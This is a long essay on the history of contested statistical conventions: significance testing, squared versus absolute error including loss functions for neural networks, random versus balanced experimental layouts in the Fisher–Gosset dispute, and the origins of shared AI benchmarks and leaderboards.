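In 2019 Amrhein, Greenland and McShane called in *Nature* for scientists to retire statistical significance, with the support of more than 800 signatories. They would keep p-values but stop dividing results into significant and non-significant. They cited surveys of 791 articles in which about half the authors had wrongly treated a non-significant result as showing no effect. An editorial that year in the Statistical Association's journal, *The American Statistician*, made much the same argument. But the association's president then appointed a task force, which concluded in 2021 that p-values and significance tests, when properly applied and interpreted, make conclusions more rigorous.

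Practice has shifted a little. In 2019 the *New England Journal of Medicine* began asking authors to report secondary results as estimates with confidence intervals, without p-values, when they had no plan for handling multiple comparisons. Bogdan (2025), in *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, analysed about 240,000 psychology articles from 2004 to 2024. Among significant results, the share with p-values between .01 and .05 fell from 32 to 26 percent, which is roughly what one would expect from studies of real effects with 80 percent power. Sample sizes also grew. This is encouraging, though we can't tell from these figures which reform was responsible, and selective reporting can also lower p-values.

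Schimmack believes that confidence intervals are now replacing significance tests in psychology. This may be premature, because many readers only check whether the interval includes zero, which is the old test in another form. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration, which has long expected conventional tests, published draft guidance on how companies can use Bayesian methods, the main rival, in trials of drugs and biological products. The 5 percent level is still the usual standard in psychology and medicine.

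### The five questions applied to the 5 percent test

The merged procedure had several workable rivals. By 1956 Neyman could point to many published tables of power, and a confidence interval needs little arithmetic beyond what a test already requires. The case for Bayesian methods is weaker, because the coin example is easy to work out by hand but many realistic problems had to wait for fast computers.

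Neyman, Pearson and Jeffreys, who were as competent as Fisher, defended the rival approaches. Within psychology, Skinner, the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl and the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce all condemned routine significance testing, though much of their criticism came after textbooks had made the practice standard.

Printed tables, textbooks that taught a single recipe, and editors who needed a quick way to sort a growing pile of manuscripts had more influence on which procedure became standard than any comparison of results. But Fisher's test was also easier for beginners, because it didn't require them to specify an alternative hypothesis, how serious each kind of error would be, or any prior probabilities. For that reason, it might have spread under almost any historical circumstances.

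*Has the rival since been tested on equal terms?* Statisticians can compare error rates on simulated data, but the methods answer different questions, so no single score can rank them. It matters more whether a science learns faster with one method than with another, and no one has run an experiment to test that. The changes at the two psychology journals come closest, but neither had a proper comparison group, and most authors at both journals had trained on the old procedure.

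Switching to exact p-values and confidence intervals would now take little computation, since ordinary software can print both together. The hard part would be retraining authors, reviewers and teachers, as Loftus discovered. Editors would also lose a filter that is easy to apply and would have to judge the size and credibility of each effect case by case.

Some check on whether chance could explain a result seems nearly necessary for any science with noisy data, as the year without tests at *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* suggests. But the 5 percent threshold was a contested choice. Particle physicists do well with a much stricter threshold, about one chance in 3.5 million, for announcing a discovery. Teaching the procedure as the only one was also a choice, and it is harder to excuse because many textbooks left out objections that were already in print.

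## Squared error against absolute error

A significance test on a set of measurements usually depends on their standard deviation, the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. Another way to measure spread is to average the distances themselves. Someone fitting a line to data can likewise minimise either the sum of the squared errors (*least squares*) or the sum of the errors' sizes, ignoring sign (*least absolute deviations*). Squaring became standard in the nineteenth century, although least absolute deviations is about fifty years older than least squares.

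### Five readings and one slip of the pen

Suppose someone takes readings of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 and wants a single number, m, to represent them. The two methods choose the m that minimises one of these sums over the readings x:

squared error: Σ (x − m)²

absolute error: Σ |x − m|

The squared sum is always smallest at the mean, and the absolute sum is always smallest at the median, the middle reading. The mean and median are both 12 here. Moving m from 12 to 13 brings it one unit closer to two readings and one unit further from the other three, so the absolute sum rises.

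Now suppose the person writes down the 14 as 54. The median is still 12, but the mean rises to 20, which is higher than every correct reading.

| | m = 12 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute errors | 46 | 68 |
| Sum of squared errors | 1,770 | 1,450 |

At m = 12, the bad reading contributes 1,764 of the total squared error of 1,770. Reducing that one error lowers the total so much that minimizing squared error gives a worse fit to the other four readings.

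The same thing happens with a fitted line. If the readings come from five successive days, the least-squares line rises by 9 a day. The least-absolute line rises by 1 a day, passes exactly through the four correct readings and misses the fifth by 40.

Squared error gives a poor answer here only because the 54 is a mistake. If the numbers were a shop's daily takings and the 54 was real, an owner who wanted the week's total would need the mean. Five times 20 is the correct total of 100, while five times 12 is only 60.

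### From Boscovich to Gauss

In the 1750s the Jesuit scientist Roger Boscovich wanted to know whether the Earth bulges at the equator. The statistician Stephen Portnoy recounts the work in Significance's *The shock of the mean* (2018). Boscovich had measurements of the length of one degree of latitude at five different latitudes. On a bulging Earth, this length should rise in a nearly straight line with the squared sine of the latitude. Each pair of measurements gives a slope, so there were ten slopes, but one was negative, which is inconsistent with a bulging Earth. In 1755 Boscovich and Christopher Maire suggested averaging only the middle eight. A few years later Boscovich proposed a more principled method, which was to consider only lines whose errors add up to zero and choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute errors. He found this line with a geometric construction.

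A generation later Pierre-Simon Laplace proved that the median minimises the sum of absolute errors, but he had no practical way to apply the criterion to problems with several unknowns, such as astronomers' orbit calculations. Adrien-Marie Legendre's method of least squares, published in 1805, could solve such problems. The statistician H. A. David writes in *Early Sample Measures of Variability* (1998) that it had "instant success". Carl Friedrich Gauss claimed to have used the method earlier. In *Gauss and the Invention of Least Squares* (1981), Stigler concludes that Gauss probably had, but that he had failed to communicate the idea to anyone else.

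Gauss's book of 1809 added a justification from probability. Suppose that errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, so that the probability of an error e is proportional to exp(−h²e²), where h is larger for more precise instruments. The probabilities of independent errors multiply, so

probability of all the errors ∝ exp(−h² × sum of squared errors)

and the most probable answer is the one with the smallest sum of squares. But if the probability of an error is proportional to exp(−|e|/θ), a curve with a sharper peak and longer tails that Laplace had studied, the same reasoning leads to least absolute deviations. The argument is therefore only as good as the case for the normal curve, and Gauss had derived that curve by assuming that the mean is the most probable value. Waterhouse (1990), in *Gauss's first argument for least squares*, deals with this argument, which historians have criticised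 as circular. Laplace soon supplied a better reason to expect normal errors, which is that the sum of many small independent influences tends to follow the normal curve.

### Convenience and optimality

Squares had a practical advantage that did not depend on any theory of errors. To fit a line y = a + bx to n points, one solves two ordinary equations:

Σy = na + bΣx

Σxy = aΣx + bΣx²

For the five readings with the slip, the equations are 100 = 5a + 15b and 390 = 15a + 55b, which give b = 9 and a = −7. Each additional unknown adds one more equation of the same kind, and astronomers already knew how to solve such systems by hand.

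Absolute errors give no such equations, because the absolute value has a corner at zero, where it has no derivative. Gauss noticed that some best fit passes exactly through as many observations as there are unknowns, so one could in principle try every combination. Fitting a straight line to five points means trying ten combinations. Fitting an orbit, which has six unknowns, to twenty observations means trying 38,760, each with six equations to solve. Portnoy, in *Significance*, suggests that the search would have been feasible for many of Gauss's smaller data sets, which is plausible for a line but harder to believe for an orbit.

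In the 1820s Gauss conceded that his squared measure of error was arbitrary, but wrote that Laplace's absolute measure was "no less arbitrary than mine", because mathematics cannot settle whether doubling an error makes it twice as bad, or worse. He preferred squares partly for their "wonderful simplicity and generality".

Another result from this period, now known as the Gauss–Markov theorem, seems to make the normal curve unnecessary. If errors average zero, are uncorrelated and have the same finite variance, least squares gives the least variable estimates of any method that is right on average and uses a weighted sum of the observations. Hampel (1973) argues in *Robust Estimation* that the restriction to weighted sums is far too severe. The theorem does not cover the median, for example, because the median is not a weighted sum with fixed weights.

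Laplace had already worked out in 1818 when the median beats the mean. In large samples from a symmetric error curve, it does so if

f(0) > 1 / (2σ)

where f(0) is the height of the curve at its centre and σ is the standard deviation. The normal curve has a height of 0.40/σ, so the mean wins. The sharper curve has a height of 0.71/σ, so the median wins. Laplace nevertheless went on calling least squares "the most advantageous method".

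### Eddington, Fisher and Tukey

For measuring spread, absolute error was more convenient than squared error, because adding up errors by hand is quicker than squaring them first. H. A. David finds that this was long the main argument for the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean. The astronomer Arthur Eddington argued instead, in a 1914 book on the motions of stars, that the mean absolute deviation could be the better measure for the errors that occur in practice.

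Fisher's reply, *A mathematical Examination of the Methods of determining the Accuracy of Observation* (1920), showed that with normal errors and large samples, the mean absolute deviation is only 1/(π − 2), or about 87.6 percent, as efficient as the standard deviation. An astronomer using absolute errors would need about 114 observations to measure spread as accurately as one using squared errors could with 100. Fisher also proved that, for a normal sample, once the sample standard deviation is known, neither the mean absolute deviation nor any other statistic gives any more information about the spread.

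That seemed to settle the matter until 1960, when the Princeton statistician John Tukey published a study of samples that are almost normal. His colleague Charles Winsor had taught him to beware of extreme values, and he found that other statisticians disagreed about how much they mattered. *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) describes a quiz in the article. Most errors come from one normal curve, and a small share come from another with the same centre and three times the standard deviation. Tukey asked readers whether the 88 percent would go up, go down or stay the same as that share grows.

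It goes up, and very fast. If ε is the share of errors from the wider curve, the relative efficiency in large samples is

[(3(1 + 80ε)/(1 + 8ε)² − 1) / 4] ÷ [π(1 + 8ε)/(2(1 + 2ε)²) − 1]

which gives these values:

| Errors from the wider curve | Efficiency of mean absolute deviation relative to standard deviation |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 102% |
| 1 in 100 | 144% |
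| 5 in 100 | 203% |
| 10 in 100 | 190% |

The two measures are equally reliable at a share of 0.0018, or about two observations in a thousand. (Tukey's article printed 0.018, which the Swiss statistician Peter Huber later corrected.) The share is this small because the reliability of the standard deviation depends on the fourth powers of the errors. An error three times as large has a fourth power 81 times as large, so two such errors in a thousand raise the average fourth power by 16 percent but the average square by only 1.6 percent.

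Fisher and Tukey were both right, since Fisher assumed exactly normal errors and Tukey assumed nearly normal ones. They leave open which assumption fits real data, and looking at a typical sample cannot settle it, because about two-thirds of the errors from Tukey's wider curve fall within three ordinary standard deviations of the centre, where they look unremarkable.

The evidence from real data mostly supports Eddington. Hampel collected reports of gross errors, such as misread instruments and misplaced decimal points, and concluded that 5 to 10 percent of values are typically wrong. A spot check of medical data in one clinic found 8 to 12 percent. Even large, careful sets of astronomical measurements had somewhat longer tails than the normal curve.

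Tukey's result is about measuring spread, though people sometimes stretch it further. For estimating the centre, the median is only 64 percent as efficient as the mean under a normal curve, and it matches the mean only when about a tenth of the errors come from the wider curve. A mean that leaves out the top and bottom 6 percent of the readings is a compromise that does better than either. According to Hampel, it stays above about 95 percent efficiency over that whole range. The mean absolute deviation isn't very resistant to large errors either. The slip from 14 to 54 multiplies it by 11 and the standard deviation by 12.

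Hampel also explains how statisticians managed with squared error for so long. Many of them inspected the data and removed outliers before calculating anything, which made their method safer in practice than the textbook version. This protection disappears when a computer processes the data and nobody inspects it.

### After computers removed the obstacle

Linear programming, a technique for minimising a sum subject to linear constraints, made least absolute deviations practical. It writes each error as u − v, where neither u nor v can be negative, and minimises the total of all the u's and v's. This avoids the absolute value's sharp corner at zero, where it has no derivative. At the minimum, one of each pair is zero and the other is the size of the error, so the total is the sum of the absolute errors.

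Portnoy and Koenker (1997), in *The Gaussian hare and the Laplacian tortoise*, sped up large absolute-error calculations by a factor of 10 to 100 by combining newer algorithms with a step that first shrinks the problem. This made minimizing absolute error competitive in speed with minimizing squared error for problems of every size. Their theoretical results suggest that minimizing absolute error can be faster when there are enough observations and few unknowns.

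*Regression Quantiles* (Koenker and Bassett, 1978) generalised the absolute method by giving errors above and below the line different weights. Equal weights give least absolute deviations. If errors above the line are weighted nine times as heavily as errors below it, about 90 percent of the observations fall beneath the best line. A researcher can use such lines to see whether, say, high earners' wages are growing faster than typical wages, which a single line through the averages would not show.

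*Robust statistics*, the study of methods that still work when their assumptions are slightly wrong, produced many compromises. Huber's 1964 method squares small errors but uses a penalty that grows linearly beyond a chosen limit. With a limit of 1.5, its estimate for the five readings is 12, with or without the slip. In 1970 and 1971, a group at Princeton that included Tukey, Huber and Hampel compared more than sixty ways of estimating a centre on simulated data. Hampel writes that they included the ordinary mean mainly to show how bad it is.

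Squared error still remained the default. Inertia must be part of the explanation, but *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (Huber, 2002) gives a better one: people find it hard to understand what the alternatives are doing. A user needs to know how much each observation affects the answer and how uncertain that answer is. Least squares has old, familiar formulas for both, while robust methods often rely on obscure algorithms. Tukey advised running a standard method and a robust one, and thinking hard only if the results differ enough to matter.

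Squared error is also the right tool when people want an average because they care about a total, as many do. Its sensitivity to large values is then desirable. Hampel concedes that robust methods are unsuitable for estimating, for example, the average of a very unequal set of incomes.

### The same question in neural networks

Neural networks learn by minimising a *loss*, a measure of how wrong their outputs are. When the output is a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, the customary loss is squared error. When the network has to choose among classes, such as "cat" and "dog", the customary loss is *cross-entropy*. A step called softmax turns the network's scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the loss is

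−log(probability given to the correct class)

Cross-entropy loss is 0.11 when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when it gives that class a probability of 0.01. Language models use this loss in pretraining, with every possible next token as a class. Squared error is the neglected alternative. It drops the softmax step and pushes the raw score of the correct class towards 1 and all the others towards 0.

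Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, could find few experiments or theoretical arguments that justified preferring cross-entropy for classification, so they tested it against squared loss. They trained published language, speech and vision networks with both losses from five random starting points and averaged the results. Squared loss did as well or better in 22 of 28 tasks, including 12 of 14 in language and 7 of 8 in speech recognition.

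| Task and network | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases, BERT (accuracy) | 83.8% | 82.1% |
| Recognising paraphrases, LSTM+CNN (accuracy) | 73.2% | 69.4% |
| Predicting text, text8 data (accuracy) | 73.2% | 72.8% |
| Predicting text, enwik8 data (accuracy) | 76.7% | 77.5% |
| Transcribing audiobooks, VGG+BLSTM (word errors) | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| Classifying photographs, ResNet-50 (accuracy) | 76.2% | 76.1% |
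| Classifying photographs, EfficientNet (accuracy) | 74.6% | 77.0% |

Several of the 22 were ties, and many of the other gaps were a few tenths of a point, so "about equal" is a fairer summary than "better". That is still impressive, because the networks' designers had tuned them for cross-entropy. Hui and Belkin removed softmax and changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. They kept the other settings, though most tasks with 42 or more classes also needed rescaling to give the correct class more weight. When they limited squared loss to the same number of passes through the data as cross-entropy, it kept most of its advantage, though its word-error rate on the audiobooks rose from 9.8 to 10.3 percent.

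Other comparisons are mixed. Hui and Belkin report that Kline and Berardi favoured cross-entropy in 2005 after testing very small networks, while Golik and colleagues found in 2013 that squared error did better if the network started from good pretrained weights. Demirkaya and colleagues argued in 2020 that cross-entropy makes training easier when there are many classes, but that rescaling makes squared error competitive on a 100-class image dataset. In 2021 Muthukumar and colleagues proved that squared error and another popular classification loss produce the same classifier for some models with far more parameters than data points.

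None of this shows that squared loss would work for a large language model. The largest tasks in Hui and Belkin's experiments had 1,000 classes, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more. It also needs probabilities to generate text, and raw scores trained with squared loss need not be positive or add up to one. Cross-entropy supplies probabilities directly, although Hui and Belkin point out that modern networks' probabilities are often unreliable measures of confidence.

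### Was squared error a choice?

Absolute error was a workable alternative to squared error for some tasks. It was easier to use for measuring spread, and Boscovich's construction was good enough for fitting a line through a handful of points. But before computers, nobody had a practical alternative to least squares for fitting an orbit with six unknowns, so the astronomers who made the method famous had little choice but to use it.

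Absolute error had competent defenders. Boscovich and Laplace developed it, Eddington defended it based on experience with real observations, and Tukey showed numerically why that experience deserved more weight than Fisher had given it.

Squared error won out over absolute error for two reasons that people often conflate. It was easier to calculate, which made least squares an early example of a method that spread because it suited the available equipment, in this case pen and paper. There were also proofs that it is best under certain conditions. Ease of calculation is no longer a reason to prefer it, and the proofs justify it only for data with exactly normal errors, which are rare.

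Researchers have compared these methods on equal terms more thoroughly than they have for most conventions, because they can simulate data with any kind of error and check which method comes closest to the known answer. No method is best in every case. The compromises between squared and absolute error are slightly less accurate on perfect data but much less affected by bad data. This makes them a better default than either pure method for an analyst who wants to describe the bulk of the data and won't inspect it first. In classification, Hui and Belkin's comparison was reasonably fair at the scale they tried.

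An analyst can now switch from squared to absolute error by changing a line of code and learning to interpret the output. A whole field would also have to replace the standard errors, textbook formulas and habits that go with squared error. The developer of a large language model would have to repeat pretraining to try another loss at full scale, and accuracy gains of a few tenths of a point on small tasks are a weak reason to pay for that.

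## Random assignment against balanced layouts in experiments

Before measuring anything, an experimenter has to decide which plots, patients or villages will get the treatment. Most experimenters now leave this to chance. Fisher argued for doing so in the 1920s and 1930s against William Sealy Gosset, a Guinness brewer who published as "Student" and devised Student's t-test. Gosset preferred to lay out the treatments in a balanced pattern.

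The dispute was about how to run experiments on uneven soil. In 1910 researchers at the Rothamsted station harvested an acre of wheat in 500 small plots. They had picked the acre because it looked uniform and had treated all of it alike. In Rothamsted Research's *The Technique of Field Experiments* (1932), a set of conference papers, Fisher reports that the yield still ranged from about 27 bushels an acre in the poorest areas to about 37 in the best. If a useless fertiliser had been spread only on the best areas, it would have seemed to raise the yield by more than a third compared with the poorest.

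### Eight plots in a row

Suppose a farmer wants to compare two varieties of barley, A and B, on eight plots in a row whose fertility rises steadily from 1 to 8. Gosset's favourite pattern was ABBAABBA, in which A gets plots 1, 4, 5 and 8, and B gets plots 2, 3, 6 and 7. The fertility values add up to 18 for each variety, so neither gets better soil overall, and the same is true for any steady slope.

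The simplest random method is to draw four of the eight plots from a hat for A, which can happen in 70 ways. If the fertilities of A's plots add up to S, the soil alone makes A's average look better than B's by

(S − 18) / 2

Over the 70 splits, this error has a standard deviation of about 1.7. It is zero in only 8 splits. In 24 splits it is 2 or more in either direction, and it reaches 4 in the 2 splits that put all the best plots in one group and all the worst in the other.

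Anyone who knows about the slope would prefer ABBAABBA to a randomly drawn layout. Gosset wrote in his last article that it would be "pedantic" to continue with an arrangement that the experimenter knew was likely to mislead.

### What the balanced pattern costs

In a later note on *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926), Fisher explained that experimenters had been confusing the aim of making a comparison precise with the aim of finding out how precise it is. Balance helps with the first but makes the second harder.

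An experimenter judges the error of a trial from how much plots with the same variety differ. The usual estimate of the variance of the difference between the two averages is

(s_A² + s_B²) / 4

where s_A² and s_B² are the variances among the four A plots and among the four B plots. Averaged over the 70 random splits, this comes to 3, which is exactly the true variance of the soil error. For ABBAABBA it comes to 3.5, although the soil error is zero. The farmer has made an excellent comparison and will believe that it is a poor one.

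The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose old drains cross the field at regular intervals, so that the fertilities run 5, 3, 3, 5, 5, 3, 3, 5. With ABBAABBA, every A plot has a fertility of 5 and every B plot has 3. A appears better by 2, and the estimated error is zero because plots with the same variety do not differ. A random draw would produce this split or its mirror image only 2 times in 70, so it would protect the farmer even if the farmer did not know about the drains.

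### Gosset and Fisher

The economist Stephen Ziliak, a strong defender of Gosset, tells the story from the letters in *Field Experiments in Economics* (Ziliak, 2011). Gosset had recommended comparing small neighbouring plots as early as 1911. In 1923 he told Fisher that a potato experiment Fisher had analysed was "quite badly planned". That year he also published results for eight varieties of barley on 193 plots, and calculated that a chessboard layout had been as accurate as a random layout would have been on twice the land. Fisher had not yet proposed randomising within small blocks of land, which would have recovered some of that gain. When Fisher sent him the proofs of *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* in 1924, Gosset replied that random layouts would need "a large lunatic asylum for the operators", who he said made enough mistakes already.

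Experimenters had good practical reasons to prefer balanced layouts. *The resisted rise of randomisation in experimental design* (Berry, 2015) describes the half-drill strip, which Gosset developed with the barley breeder Edwin Beaven. The farmer divides the box of a seed drill in two, puts variety A in one half and variety B in the other, and drives up and down the field. Because the drill turns round at each end, the strips fall in the order ABBA. Frank Engledow and Udny Yule of Cambridge objected in 1926 that sowing random plots meant either constantly reshuffling seed packets or walking back and forth over prepared soil, and that workers would mislabel sheaves. The National Institute of Agricultural Botany used half-drill strips in its main trials throughout the 1930s, partly because ordinary farms could run them and visiting farmers could see the results.

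Barbacki and Fisher (1936), in *A Test of the Supposed Precision of Systematic Arrangements*, tried to settle the question with data. They took the yields of 1,500 rows of a single variety of wheat, grouped them into imaginary half-drill strips, and labelled the strips ABBA across the field. Since all the wheat was the same, any difference between A and B was error, and it came to 1.745 percent of the average yield. If they had chosen between ABBA and BAAB at random for each group of four strips, the standard error would have been only 0.699 percent. An experimenter using the fixed pattern could have estimated the error as 0.659 percent by grouping the strips in fours or 0.897 percent by pairing them, with no reason to prefer either figure.

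This is weak evidence about precision because it comes from one field, and a particular pattern can be unlucky on a single field. The ambiguity in the estimated error is more serious because it would arise on any field.

Gosset died in 1937 while working on a reply. The article, which appeared in 1938, conceded that balanced layouts detect small real differences less often than random ones, but claimed that they detect large ones more often. Neyman and Pearson (1938), in *Note on some points in student's paper*, filled in explanations that he had meant to add. On the eight sloping plots, Gosset's claim is correct. The table counts the layouts in which a t-test at the 5 percent level finds a significant difference, if the slope is the only source of error:

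| True advantage of A | ABBAABBA | Random splits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 4 of 70 |
| 3 | Never | 17 of 70 |
| 5 | Always | 39 of 70 |

The top row supports Fisher. Random splits produce false alarms 5.7 percent of the time, close to the 5 percent the test is designed to give. The balanced layout's rate depends entirely on the soil. It is zero on this slope but would be 100 percent over the regularly spaced drains.

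The argument continued after Gosset's death. Yates (1939) replied in *The comparative advantages of systematic and randomized arrangements*, a 27-page article in Biometrika, which had published Gosset's last paper.

Ziliak counts Neyman, Pearson and Jeffreys among Gosset's supporters. Neyman did defend the half-drill strip in 1935, while admitting that its estimate of error was "not quite correct". Jeffreys fits the list poorly, because in the abstract of *Random and systematic arrangements* (1939) he generally agrees with Fisher's advice to remove known effects as accurately as possible and randomise the rest. The statistician Terry Speed sides with Gosset on the narrower question of precision. In *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"* (1990), he sees little doubt that the half-drill strip's gain in precision outweighed any theoretical fault.

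### From farms to hospitals and villages

By then most of the profession had already adopted Fisher's principles. Speed points out that in 1926 Fisher could not have named one experiment successfully designed and analysed on them. Yet by 1935 many national agricultural research organisations were using them, on crops including sugar in Australia, rubber in Malaya and tea in India. Speed attributes much of this rapid spread to Rothamsted's central place in agricultural research across the British Empire, which brought in enquiries, as well as volunteers who took the methods home.

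The philosopher Charles Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow used random assignment in 1885, well before Fisher, and researchers in education and political science were trying it in the 1920s. Fisher's books gave it a theory, and it became the standard in medicine after the British Medical Research Council's 1948 trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis. The trial's statistician, Austin Bradford Hill, had a reason for randomizing that does not apply to crop experiments. Many earlier trials had alternated patients between treatments, so a doctor could know which treatment the next patient would get and choose whom to enrol accordingly. Random allocations in sealed envelopes prevented that.

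Gosset himself had documented a similar problem. In 1930, about 20,000 Scottish schoolchildren took part in an experiment on free milk, and teachers could swap children between the groups if random or alphabetical selection had left them looking unequal. The teachers seem to have given the milk to the smaller, poorer children, so the comparison was biased from the start. Gosset proposed balancing the groups more carefully by using about 50 pairs of identical twins. A believer in random assignment would say that the teachers should not have been allowed to swap children.

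Random assignment later spread to social policy. From the late 1960s the United States government tested income guarantees on randomly chosen families, and since the 1990s development economists have randomly assigned schools and villages to programmes such as deworming.

### How balance came back

Fisher recommended randomising within a planned layout, never across all the plots at once. His 1932 conference paper divides soil variation into differences the experimenter knows about, which the layout removes, and the rest, which randomisation handles. The usual method is *blocking*, which means dividing the land into small, fairly uniform blocks and randomising separately within each. *Methods of Field Experimentation and the Statistical Analysis of the Results* (Wishart, 1932) gives the example of nine fertiliser combinations for potatoes, each grown once in each of four blocks. Without the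 blocks, the estimated error variance would have been about 60 percent higher.

Blocking is harder when patients differ in age, weight, blood pressure and many other ways. With ten unrelated characteristics, the chance that at least one differs significantly between two random groups at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent, as Li, Ding and Rubin note in *Asymptotic Theory of Rerandomization in Treatment-Control Experiments* (2016). Morgan and Rubin formalised a remedy in *Rerandomization to improve covariate balance in experiments* (2012). The experimenter decides in advance how much imbalance is acceptable, draws an assignment, and draws again if the imbalance exceeds that limit. Rubin had asked his adviser, William Cochran, what to do about a bad draw. Cochran had asked Fisher the same question, and Fisher reportedly said that he would draw again if the experiment had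 not started.

Fisher left this out of his published theory, and *Rerandomization with Diminishing Covariate Imbalance and Diverging Number of Covariates* (2021) gives one reason why the practice was slow to spread. It complicates the analysis, and people who redrew often analysed their data as though they had not. A correct test compares the result only with assignments that the rule would have accepted. For the eight plots, the options are:

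| Rule | Possible layouts | Standard deviation of soil error | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any four plots | 70 | 1.73 | 0.03 |
| One A and one B in each neighbouring pair | 16 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Redraw until the soil error is 0.5 or less | 22 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| ABBA or BAAB in each half | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always ABBAABBA | 1 | 0 | None |

The last column is for a test that compares the observed difference with those the other permitted layouts would have given. A stricter rule reduces the soil error but leaves fewer layouts to compare. The smaller number of layouts hardly matters in larger experiments, since even a choice between ABBA and BAAB in each of twenty groups allows more than a million.

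Ziliak still argues that economists chose the wrong side, and that random assignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding causes. He is right about the second point, but the random layouts he compares with ABBA have five or six plots of one variety bunched at the poor end of a row of eight, which blocking would have prevented. His case is good against unrestricted randomization but much weaker against randomizing within blocks, as Fisher recommended.

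*A Theory of Experimenters* (Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues, 2020) explains when each side is right. An experimenter who cares only about doing well according to their own beliefs never needs to randomise. A random design's expected performance is the average over the layouts it might produce, so the best of those layouts does at least as well. The paper also shows that, for certain beliefs, the most closely balanced layout is best. But for any fixed layout, some pattern in the world would make the results misleading. Experimenters who also want a guarantee against such patterns, perhaps because they have to convince people with other beliefs, should randomise if the sample is large enough. In a small sample, the loss of precision may outweigh the benefit of that guarantee.

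Redrawing is a compromise between these aims, and Banerjee and colleagues find that the guarantee weakens very slowly as the number of redraws grows. They advise choosing from, say, the best-balanced tenth of possible assignments rather than requiring a fixed amount of balance, because a fixed requirement might rule out almost every assignment in a sample that is hard to balance.

### A contested choice with good reasons behind it

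Balanced layouts were a workable alternative to random ones, and in some ways more practical, because they suited the farm machinery of the time. Gosset and Beaven drew on decades of field experience to defend them, and Neyman gave them qualified support.

Rothamsted's influence helps explain why random assignment spread so fast, before there was much evidence for it, but not why it also became standard outside agriculture, in medicine. The convention was contested but well founded, because Fisher had the stronger general argument. A balanced layout protects only against the causes the experimenter knows to balance, while random assignment also protects against causes nobody has thought of. It also lets critics accept the result without trusting the experimenter's judgement.

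Statisticians have compared the two methods on equal terms, using fields planted with a single crop and calculations like those above. Fixed patterns tend to do better where the soil changes smoothly across the field, but most of their advantage disappears when the random design uses blocks. Researchers have since accepted Gosset's argument for balance, and an experimenter with good background data can now add it to a random design with a few lines of code. Returning to fixed patterns would have a far greater downside, because regulators, journals and sceptical colleagues would lose their main reason for believing the results.

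Random assignment, within limits that remove known differences, is close to a necessity for anyone who has to persuade strangers. Randomizing without such limits was never necessary, and Fisher did not defend it.

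## Shared test sets and leaderboards as the measure of progress

AI researchers compare their systems by running them on the same benchmark and ranking the scores on a public leaderboard. This lets sceptics accept a result without having to trust whoever produced it, as random assignment does in experiments. In machine learning, a high place on a leaderboard has long been the most persuasive evidence for a new method. Until the 1980s, however, AI researchers judged one another's work mostly by its theory and by how impressive the demonstration was.

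### How a common task works

Leaderboards grew out of the *common task method*. An organiser publishes an exact description of the task, a set of training examples and the scoring program, but holds back a second set of examples. Competitors build whatever they like from the training data, and the organiser scores every system in the same way on the hidden examples. The second set must be hidden because a program that had merely memorised the training examples would score perfectly on them and might be useless on anything new.

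*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s. Programs learn from 60,000 labelled images, and the score is the share of another 10,000 that they label correctly. The test images are public, as they are for many later benchmarks, so the benchmark relies on researchers not to train on them.

For speech recognition, the usual score is the *word error rate*:

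(wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

If someone says "do not open the valve" and the program leaves out either "the" or "not", the error rate is the same: 1/5, or 20 percent. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research based partly on interviews, reports that researchers knew such measures were crude. But the score was quick and cheap to calculate, and it gave famous laboratories no advantage.

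### Pierce's attacks and Wayne's contests

*Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (Liberman, 2015) traces the method to a funding crisis that began with John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team that built the first transistor. In 1966 Pierce chaired a committee on machine translation, which politely reported that the results so far were poor and that money should go to realistic, short-range goals. Funders inferred a harsher judgment, and American support for machine translation fell to zero for more than twenty years.

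Pierce was harsher about speech recognition. In a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, he compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways and that nobody learned anything from: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tried once more between 1972 and 1975, with programs that were supposed to understand what a speaker meant. It judged the project a failure, and the United States funded neither field for the next decade.

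Pierce had a point about how AI researchers assessed progress. DARPA at first funded people rather than projects, starting with a $2.2 million grant to MIT in 1963. According to an official history quoted by Koch and Peterson, programme managers in the 1980s often lacked the expertise to judge the work and relied on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when researchers presented it. A senior researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered the performance metric as "Oh my God it does that?" Liberman counted 34 presentations at a 1983 conference on applied language processing, and none used a published data set or a formal measure.

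Most sciences rely on the judgement of peers, who can weigh many virtues at once, such as how much a theory explains and how simple it is. In AI, peer judgement settled very little because researchers disagreed about what intelligence was and their computers could handle only toy problems, so no school had to admit defeat. When commercial *expert systems*, which reasoned from hand-written rules, disappointed investors in the late 1980s, the field had no other record of progress to show its sponsors.

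By then DARPA had started trying another approach. Liberman credits Charles Wayne, who was on loan from the National Security Agency, with designing a speech programme in 1985 that was meant to withstand Pierce's criticisms. The government's standards institute, now called NIST, would score everyone on shared data, and participants would have to reveal their methods when they heard their results. (Koch and Peterson credit the idea to another DARPA manager, Allen Sears, and say Wayne organised the first contest in 1987.) Pierce's followers replied that you can't turn water into gasoline, whatever you measure, and researchers complained that the programme was like being back in first grade.

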